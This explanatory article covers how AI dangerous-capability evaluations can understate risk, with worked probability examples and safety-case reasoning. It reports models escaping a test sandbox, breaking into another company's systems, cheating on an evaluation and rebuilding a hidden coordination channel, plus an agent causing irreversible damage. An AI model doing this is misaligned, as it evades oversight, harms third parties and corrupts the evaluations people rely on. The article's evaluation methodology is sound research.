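# How AI capability tests that are too easy understate risk, and how to adjust their results

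## What dangerous-capability tests measure and what they decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm possible, such as breaking into a company's network unaided or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. The tests measure a model's ability, regardless of its inclinations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may be dangerous simply because it obediently helps a malicious user.

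CSIS calls a skill "dangerous" only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so many impressive skills don't qualify. A person who gets a good explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges, but the same explanation could be more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry. An evaluator therefore has to specify both the harm and the actor who might cause it, whether a person or the model acting alone. The capability of concern is the ability that would make that harm possible for that actor.

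### What hangs on the result

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities to find out when precautions against misuse become necessary, because those precautions can slow development and get in the way of legitimate users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of precaution. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring its users, make a released model harder to abuse. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training.

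That point is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger precautions are needed. The DeepMind report places it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. Someone then has to define the level precisely. If the threshold is helping an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" raises the danger, they must decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count.

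Several companies have written thresholds into published policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Test results under these policies inform decisions about safeguards and further development, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists promises to halt development if a capability of concern emerges before the matching precautions are in place. A score can affect whether a company releases a model and to whom, how closely it guards the weights, and whether it continues training the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* counts the EU's AI Act among the frameworks that increasingly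 require testing before deployment.

If a test misses a dangerous ability, developers may release the model without safeguards. False alarms hold back useful products, and Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that they may also make people less willing to believe a later alarm about a real danger.

### One case, from feared harm to decision

Gekker and colleagues at the security company Pattern Labs recommend starting a test's design from the decision it will inform. Before writing any tasks, the designer first asks who will use the result and for what, then describes who might do harm and how, identifies the ability that would make the critical difference, and sets the level at which that ability becomes dangerous.

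One fear is that someone could use an AI model to seize control of a whole corporate network. This requires more than the ability to find a single software flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, notes that real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

Gekker and colleagues work through a related case, in which software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These attackers can already program and know the site, so help with either would change little. Gekker and colleagues focus instead on lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to more important ones. Their example threshold is a model that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. They want experts to agree on such a threshold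 while designing the test, because it is much harder to agree on what counts as dangerous once the results are in.

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" as a stand-in for the corporate attack. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview on it. The Decoder reported that the first version completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

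Anthropic decided to restrict access to the model, giving it only to a limited group of partners doing defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing, according to the security firm Airbus Protect (2026). Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic described the model as too powerful for general release. The sequence was less orderly than the design method suggests, because Anthropic announced the model and the restricted programme together, about a month before the 6-in-10 result. That score could therefore only inform decisions about a restriction already in force.

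### Why evaluators use stand-ins

"The Last Ones" is a proxy task, a task that is safe and practical to test and stands in for the capability of concern. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities, states that a proxy is useful only if performance on it correlates with the capability of concern.

The most obvious reason for using proxies is that the real activity is a crime or a catastrophe. No laboratory can give an amateur an AI model and wait to see whether they build a bioweapon. The DeepMind report's substitute is a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, gives the similar example of a set of questions about bioweapons development with a pass mark of 50%.

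Tests confined to computers can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. CSIS, citing the company's preliminary account, says the models reached the internet, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS concludes that a safe test cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory, and that testers should not try to build one that does.

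Time and money also limit the design of these tests. METR (2024) wanted its example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities to be something a small team could complete on a budget of a few million dollars. Long tasks use up such a budget quickly. An evaluator needs repeated attempts to estimate a success rate, and also needs to know how hard the task is for people, which often means paying professionals to do it. A month-long task requires a month's pay for each professional, and the developer may have produced another model by the time they finish.

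These pressures favour tasks that are short, harmless and easy to mark. Many of these tasks are therefore easier proxies, which a model can pass without having the capability of concern. A model might answer every question about a pathogen correctly but still be unable to guide an amateur through the laboratory work. Safety precautions occasionally have the opposite effect and make a test harder than the real task. Gekker and colleagues point out that testers often contain a test by cutting off internet access, which real attackers nearly always have.

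### The main forms of assessment

Question sets are the quickest tests to run. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity chosen for their relevance to misuse, and a computer can mark the answers. Such sets mostly measure knowledge, and only roughly. Gekker and colleagues observe that a model earns the same mark for a correct answer whether it understood the question, eliminated the wrong answers or guessed.

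In an agent task, evaluators connect the model to tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps towards a goal. In capture-the-flag exercises, which come from hacking competitions, the model has to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A simulated network like AISI's combines many such steps into one operation. Evaluators can also record how far the model got, which is useful when it completes 90% of an attack and then fails.

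Evaluators can use these materials in several ways, the easiest of which is to compare a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe enough to release, its developer may reasonably stop testing there. The comparison is less reassuring if the new model scores higher, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that near a threshold even a small gain in score may represent a meaningful step towards danger.

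A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes a specific obstacle. For example, if experts judge that novices who want a biological weapon are held back mainly by poor laboratory technique, the evaluator tests whether the model can help them overcome this. If it cannot, the obstacle remains. The assessment therefore depends on the experts having chosen the right obstacle, and the Forum acknowledges that a model could fail the chosen test and still help an attacker in some way nobody examined.

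The most direct method is to simulate a long part of the feared scenario with harmless materials. For human misuse, this usually means a trial in which some novices work with the model and others have only ordinary resources such as the internet. The Forum considers these simulations the most realistic assessments available, but so demanding that developers may not be able to run them for every model. Developers often start with comparisons and move to more demanding methods only if the simpler ones are inconclusive, though they may run several at once.

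### Elicitation, lower bounds and time horizons

A model's score depends on how hard testers work to get its best performance, through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training. This work is called elicitation. According to the DeepMind report, the score should reflect what the model could do after about as much improvement as a motivated attacker would carry out. If testers do less, the score may understate what the model can do.

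Even a well-elicited score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task has at least the ability the task required, and may have more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that precautions must therefore cover more ability than the test demonstrated, though the test does not show how much more.

Task length offers a common scale for such abilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work and times them. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon. A "two-hour task" takes a capable newcomer two hours. Someone who already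 knew the project might be quicker, and an AI agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the human did.

The figure holds only for the kind of work tested. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) later reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to operate a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A two-hour horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do at laboratory work.

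### A perfect score on two-hour tasks

Suppose a model passes every task in a cyber test whose longest tasks take a skilled person two hours. The test was created because people worry about an intrusion that would take a skilled attacker a month. At forty hours a week, that is about 160 hours of work, or 80 times as long as the longest tasks in the test.

The intrusion is also one long task rather than eighty short ones in a row. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of what the engineer has already tried. A model that could manage any two-hour portion of the intrusion, but failed to use on the third day what it discovered on the first, would get full marks on the test, and so would a model that could complete the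 whole operation.

If the model had failed most of the two-hour tasks, it would have seemed unlikely to manage the month-long operation. A perfect score is consistent with a wide range of abilities, yet the evaluator must still make a decision. The difficulty is growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities it tracks, which are relevant to AI research, are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

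An evaluator in this position would first establish what a pass or a failure can prove, and then compare the test tasks with the real operation. Next, they would check whether the test is too easy to show the model's full ability, and whether the testers got the model's best work. The evaluator can then look for evidence about harder tasks, choose a safety margin and reach a decision. The sections below follow that order.

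## What a pass or a failure can show

An evaluator learns less from a perfect score on two-hour tasks than from a poor one. The essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality" and illustrates it with biology tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered difficult biology questions as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and internet access. That didn't show that a model could teach a layperson to make a weapon, because laboratory work also requires adapting written procedures to a particular laboratory. The research organisation Future House therefore tested whether models could work out why a procedure had gone wrong. They did much worse than PhD-level researchers, which was reassuring at the time. If a later model passes that test, a sceptic can still argue that a novice wouldn't know what to ask or couldn't measure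 out a microlitre of liquid. The next step is a trial with novices in a real laboratory, but the essay predicts that experts would dispute a positive result there too.

Some proxy tests demand more than the capability of concern. Suppose the fear is that a skilled criminal will use a model for the most difficult parts of an attack, but the test requires the model to carry out the whole attack alone. A model that passes could almost certainly help the criminal, but one that fails may still give them all the help they need.

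| Proxy task | The model fails | The model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than the capability of concern | Strong evidence that the model lacks the capability | The question stays open: the model may have reached its limit or be able to do far more |
| Harder than the capability of concern | Weak evidence: the model may still have the capability | Strong evidence that the model has the capability |

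Whether a proxy is easy or hard depends on the harm in question. The 20-hour network attack that AISI simulated is easier than a month-long intrusion into a well-defended company, but harder than breaking into one neglected server.

Evaluators can still understate the risk after a model passes an easier proxy test. They might treat the pass as the limit of the model's ability. If the test used two-hour tasks, for example, they might choose precautions for a model that can't do anything longer. They might also dismiss the pass because the test was easy, and go on believing that the model is safe.

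*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of what the leading developers had published by mid-2025, found reasoning that is hard to distinguish from this second mistake. OpenAI gave its model o3 four biology tests. It described the first as close to saturation, meaning scores had little room left to rise. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but placed o3 below its high-risk threshold. The company may have had good reasons, but it didn't explain how it got from the scores to that conclusion.

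More recently, Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, using a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals. This version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. Both are reasons to doubt that the model has the capability, but neither is evidence that the model lacks it.

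### A worked example

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much each result should change their mind. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the evaluator thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance the model has the capability of concern. Out of 1,000 models that looked like this one before testing, 100 would have the capability and 900 wouldn't.

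Of the 100 models with the capability, 98 pass the easier proxy, as do 450 of the 900 without it. A model that passes therefore has an 18% chance of having the capability (98 of 548), compared with 0.4% for a model that fails (2 of 452).

On the harder proxy, 40% of the models with the capability pass and 1% of those without it. The evaluator does the same sums.

| Result | Models with the capability (of 100) | Models without it (of 900) | Chance that a model with this result has the capability |
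|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the easier proxy | 98 | 450 | 18% |
| Fails the easier proxy | 2 | 450 | 0.4% |
| Passes the harder proxy | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| Fails the harder proxy | 60 | 891 | 6% |

Passing the easier proxy raised the probability of danger from 10% to 18%. This result is inconclusive but mildly bad news, so an evaluator would be wrong to feel reassured by it.

A result is stronger evidence the more its frequency differs between models that have the capability and models that don't. Models with the capability pass the easier proxy about twice as often as models without it, so a pass roughly doubles the odds that a model has it, from 1:9 to about 2:9. They fail it one twenty-fifth as often (2% against 50%), so a failure divides the odds by 25. On the harder proxy, a pass multiplies the odds by 40 and a failure multiplies them by 0.6.

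*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a method of attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it works on 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence. Evaluators therefore need to know how both safe and dangerous models perform on a test.

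The probability of danger after a test also depends on the probability before it, so the same failure is less reassuring when dangerous models are more common. If the evaluator had started at 50%, perhaps because the model was much stronger than its predecessors, a failure on the easier proxy would have left a 4% chance of danger, and a pass would have raised it to 66%.

The reassuring 0.4% also depends heavily on the assumption that capable models almost never fail the easy test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar assumption in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. They wrote pairs of questions in which the harder one required every step of the easier one and more. For example, one easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one adds two windows per bedroom and asks for the number of windows. They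 estimated how often a model that solved the harder question would also solve the easier one. The estimate was 92.2% for the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, and 51% for the weakest.

Replacing 98% with 92.2% in the example raises the chance of danger after a failure from 0.4% to 1.7%. With 51%, the chance is 9.8%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a failure. Both figures come from single answers by models that are now old, and stronger models were generally more consistent. A test with many tasks and several attempts at each would also reduce the effect of careless slips. A figure like 98% is plausible for a well-run test of a current model, but the evaluator has to justify it.

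Real evaluators rarely have such figures. Outside reviewers tried a formal weighing of this kind on a Google DeepMind argument that one of its models was safe. They found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were not directly useful (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

### Whether the harm requires the tested skill

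A dangerous model might fail an easy proxy through a careless slip, but it might also lack the tested skill and not need it to cause harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a failure rules out danger only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model can cause the harm by a route the evaluators didn't anticipate, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

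An example in the guide *Safety Cases* shows how easily this can happen. One feared outcome is an AI system that supports itself financially on the internet and gradually accumulates power. As a proxy, the guide suggests testing whether the system can use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. That is much easier than surviving independently, but a system that couldn't sign up might still get money another way, such as by stealing it.

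If 30 of the 100 dangerous models in the worked example could take another route, and failed the proxy for that reason, the pass rate among dangerous models would drop from 98% to 70%. A model that failed would then have a 6% chance of being dangerous, about the same as a model that failed the harder proxy, so a failure would no longer be reassuring even though the test would still look easy.

Developers sometimes state the assumption openly. Anthropic used a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws to rule out dangerous cyber ability in its Claude 4 models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes the company as calling consistent success "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations. Anthropic's reason was that real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts. That is a good argument that real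 exploitation is harder than the exercises, but a weaker one that every dangerous operation needs exploitation, since an attacker might use persuasive emails written by a model to trick an employee into revealing a password.

DeepMind made a similar assumption when it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

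The outside reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that hadn't required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without needing to hide it, and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

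The Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were both accidents, and the first falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. But a single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, and the CrowdStrike outage is a good one. DeepMind's test results could therefore be correct without supporting its conclusion.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption for human misuse if they understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes no human would think of.

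### Why a failure sets no upper limit

A second paper by the same authors, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, goes further and argues that a pass gives a lower bound on a model's ability but a failure never gives an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they got the model's best performance.

The main evidence is a cybersecurity test run by Meta, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw. Researchers on a project called Naptime later gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5% result was therefore far below what the model could do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that the model wasn't dangerous, so Meta had reached the right conclusion from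 a bad measurement.

Barnett and Thiergart also warn about models that narrowly fail. A model can learn from material that a user gives it, so one that falls just short on every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks while doing the task.

They conclude that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. *Safety Cases* is more optimistic, and rates this type of argument as potentially strong when a model falls far short of danger. Its example is GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however cleverly someone uses it. The two positions are compatible if "strong evidence" only has to make the capability unlikely, not prove it absent. We can dismiss the risk from GPT-2 without a strict upper bound on its capabilities, but an improvement like Naptime's could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

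### Easy tests as triggers

Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for using easy tests to decide when to run full ones. Full tests are expensive, and a model far below the danger level will score so close to zero that the evaluator can't distinguish it from a slightly better model. The developer can instead run a cheaper, easier test and put off the full test until a model passes. This works as long as a model would pass the easy test before becoming dangerous, even if passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

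*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes designing tests from hardest to easiest. The developer first describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For example, a model could guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators can then build tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of these would presumably fail the limit eval too.

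A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the capability, since success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

This defence works only if the full test is ready before a model reaches the threshold, or if the developer is prepared to pause until it is. The trigger must also be low enough to go off in time, which is the purpose of an early-warning threshold. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower the trigger must be.

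Preparing a full test can take a long time. *dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a hypothetical trial in which novices try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. A developer who starts designing such a trial only after a model passes the easy test will have to make decisions for many months without the result.

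Developers may also keep using a test after models have saturated it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that models had saturated its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models didn't repeat this and said only that they were below the threshold on that test.

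### How many failed attempts are enough

The worked example treated a failure as a definite result, but a model may succeed at a task only occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For more than about 30 attempts, this chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An evaluator who sees no successes in n attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

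*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Thirty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 10%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers. It takes 29 attempts without a success to show that the success rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

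Many tests use far fewer attempts. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an agent that caused irreversible damage on one task, but only intermittently, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. If the runs were independent, ten would still miss it 17% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take 18.

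A low success rate may also not protect against someone who can keep trying. Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9.5%, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a published result in which two early Gemini models each attempted four stages of a task ten times, starting from a prepared position, and failed every time. From these failures, it calculates how many further attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. Hackers often do keep their progress, because they can fail against one machine without losing the others they control. The calculation also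 relies on the proxy's necessity assumption, that the model can't skip a stage or find another route.

Evaluators also need to check whether n counts attempts or tasks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero or near-zero scores reported by developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted separate tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. If a model fails ten tasks after 30 attempts at each, it has made 300 attempts, but the evaluator has sampled only ten tasks. The model could still solve up to 26% of similar tasks. Evaluators can't calculate this limit from a 0% score reported without a count.

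The 3/n rule applies only to tasks like the ones in the sample. If a model failed all of 300 different two-hour tasks, that would show it can do fewer than about 1% of such tasks, but it would place no statistical limit on the model's chances in a month-long intrusion. To draw a conclusion about the intrusion, the evaluator has to argue that it requires the skills the short tasks tested, and that argument depends on how closely the tasks resemble the real work.

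## Compare the test tasks with the real activity

To judge that resemblance, an evaluator can write out the harmful activity step by step, for a particular kind of attacker, and list the test conditions beside each step. For each difference, they ask whether it makes the test easier or harder than the real activity. If the test is easier, a pass is weaker evidence that the model can do the real activity, and if it is harder, a failure is weaker evidence that the model can't.

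| Difference | In a typical test | Compared with reality | What it does to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Hours of work instead of weeks | Easier | A pass may not extend to longer work |
| Dependent steps | Few steps, or a fresh start at each stage | Easier | A pass may hide errors that would build up |
| Feedback | A clear goal and an immediate result | Easier | A pass may depend on that confirmation |
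| Hands-on skill | Written answers only | Easier | A pass is weak evidence about physical work |
| Active opposition | Nobody detects or blocks the model | Easier | A pass may not hold against defenders |
| Tools | No internet and a fixed set of software | Harder | A failure may disappear with better tools |
| Other agents and people | One model working alone | Harder | A failure may disappear with help |

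The number of dependent steps matters most when a mistake is final. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If any error ended the attempt, the model would complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack only 19% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, it would finish 92% of the time. In a real operation, a clumsy step may alert defenders, who can then prevent a retry. A test without defenders can therefore be much easier than the real operation, even with the same number of steps.

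Differences in feedback between the test and the real activity are easy to overlook. Capture-the-flag exercises always contain a weakness, and retrieving the hidden text confirms that the model has found it. On a real network, an attacker might spend days on a machine with no usable flaw and might never learn that the defenders have noticed the intrusion.

Tests that use one isolated model can miss what several could do together. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, before the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI accidentally gave impossible tasks to models in training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaw and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

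The comparison also depends on who the attacker is. A written biology test leaves out most of what a novice would find difficult, but it is much closer to the real task for a well-equipped laboratory that lacks only written advice.

A test can be easier than the real activity in one respect and harder in another, and these differences don't cancel out. If a test has short tasks and no internet access, a model might pass because the tasks are short or fail because it couldn't look anything up, so neither result is strong evidence. It is usually better to remove the features that make the test harder, for example by providing a safe copy of the online material an attacker would use. A failure is then informative, even though the test is still easier than the real activity.

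### From a feared attack to a pass mark

*Safety case template for frontier AI* shows where such a comparison fits in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template's main claim is that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, even with no safeguards. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until test results can support them directly.

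The argument starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. This person uses the AI model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The concern is that the AI model could make them as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

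The template recommends testing at least the "easiest" risk models, meaning those that require the least sophisticated abilities. An AI model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. At this stage, failing an easier task is stronger evidence that the AI model can't help with advanced attacks, provided that those attacks require the basic skills. But if it can enable the basic attack, the developer still doesn't know whether it can enable the advanced ones.

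The developer then chooses proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In the template, this step is called substitution because the developer replaces the claim "the model is bad at finding flaws in real infrastructure" with "the model did badly on these exercises". The replacement is valid only if the exercises resemble the necessary steps of the real attack, or predict success at them in some other way.

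Most of the differences in the table above apply here. The exercises are shorter than a real attack, always have a solution and give immediate feedback, and nobody is defending the system. The exercises can therefore stand in for a real attack only while models fail them, and the easier they are, the sooner improving models will pass them.

The next step is to set a score threshold, and an easy task can make a dangerous model look safe at this point. Under the template, thresholds should correspond to the abilities of different attackers. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices would attempt the exercises with only internet search, and their scores would set the thresholds. Suppose that on easy exercises the non-experts score 90%, the apprentices 96% and the model 94%. The model is below the apprentice level, so the safety case appears to succeed. On harder exercises, the non-experts might score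 10%, the apprentices 40% and the model 60%, which puts the model above the apprentice level.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, the remaining differences in score may come more from slips or faulty tasks than from ability. A score of 94% is really a pass that the high threshold counts as a failure, so it isn't reassuring in the way that failing an easy task would be. Before relying on a result below the threshold, an evaluator should check that the human groups' scores are well separated.

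The template also lists ways its own argument could go wrong. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose harder or irrelevant tasks because the model does badly on them. Those failures would be less reassuring than they look. Outside experts can reduce this risk by reviewing the task selection.

Separate scores may also miss interactions between skills. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them could still be very useful to someone with the opposite strengths. Testing people working with the model would help reveal this, but according to the template, volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers.

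For attack methods that nobody has foreseen, the template relies on monitoring after release and on withdrawing the model quickly, but a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, although it suggests that assigning probabilities might be more accurate. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of four things: that it chose the right risk model, the right proxy tasks and the right threshold, and that it ran the test properly. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66%.

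### Planted errors and failed experiments

Small differences between tasks can matter just as much in biology. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats AI safety tests as scientific experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims it supports. In one test, models look for errors that someone has added to published laboratory protocols. Batalis points out that success on this test is not direct evidence that a model can help a user find out why an experiment failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

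Someone who takes the planted-error test knows that the text contains a mistake and can look for it by comparing the text with normal practice. When a real experiment fails, the written procedure may be correct, and the cause might be a bad batch of material, a faulty instrument or something the researcher did without noticing. A helper has to work out what information is missing, choose between several explanations and suggest a check, which might take days to give a result. In these respects, the test is easier than the real task, so a model could pass without being much help in a laboratory.

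The test may also be harder than the real activity in one way, because a real user can answer the model's questions or send it a photograph, while a model taking a written test usually has only the text. A model might therefore do badly on the test and still give useful help. An evaluator could come closer to the real task by describing a harmless failed experiment and letting the model ask for details.

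Multiple-choice questions also differ from the real activity because they list possible answers, which an attacker who asks a model for help won't have. In Batalis's example, someone who can't name the capital of Laos from memory may still pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

People who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. CSIS reports that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the work.

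### Scoring how similar two tasks are

Evaluators usually rely on expert judgment to decide whether a proxy is close enough to the real task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic method, in which researchers score how similar the two tasks are and show that results on one kind of task predict results on another before generalising to a dangerous task.

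Their example describes each task with 18 numbers. Four cover the thinking it requires, such as complexity and time horizon. Six cover fields of knowledge, four cover resources such as tools and coordination, and four cover features of the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. The similarity score is

S = Σwₖpₖtₖ ÷ (Σwₖpₖ × Σwₖtₖ)

where pₖ and tₖ are the proxy's and the target's ratings on feature k, and wₖ is the weight given to that feature in the field concerned.

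The method tries to predict uplift ratios. An uplift ratio is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 2 means the model doubled their performance. The researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks and calculate how strongly the proxy and target results correlate. They would then fit a curve that gives the probability that a proxy is valid at each level of similarity.

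In the worked example, the proxy is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could be used for harm. Vaccaro and colleagues give the pair a similarity score of 0.78 and the proxy an 88% probability of being valid. They chose the curve's values for illustration, and with those values even a pair with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. The formula also needs work, because doubling every weight halves the similarity score even though the weights' relative importance stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues present the method as a starting point that needs testing, so the 88% shouldn't be used as a benchmark for real proxies.

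They also give two different standards for predictive accuracy. In the main text, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on tasks that the researchers didn't use to fit the prediction. In the appendix, they call for a correlation of only 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Explaining 25% would take a correlation of 0.5.

The choice affects how much data the method needs. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero, and about 30 pairs for a correlation of 0.5. Each pair requires an uplift study on the proxy and another on the target. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every such study compare people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Researchers would also have to repeat both studies with many models to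 find out whether a particular pair is valid. The paper's review lists nine public uplift evaluations on harmful tasks.

A more basic obstacle is that the target results would have to come from the dangerous tasks that proxies are meant to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues propose establishing the relationship first on similar but distinct tasks, then extending it to the target. Researchers could do this with harmless tasks, for example by checking whether short exercises predict success on a long, legal penetration test. They would still have to assume that the pattern holds for harmful tasks.

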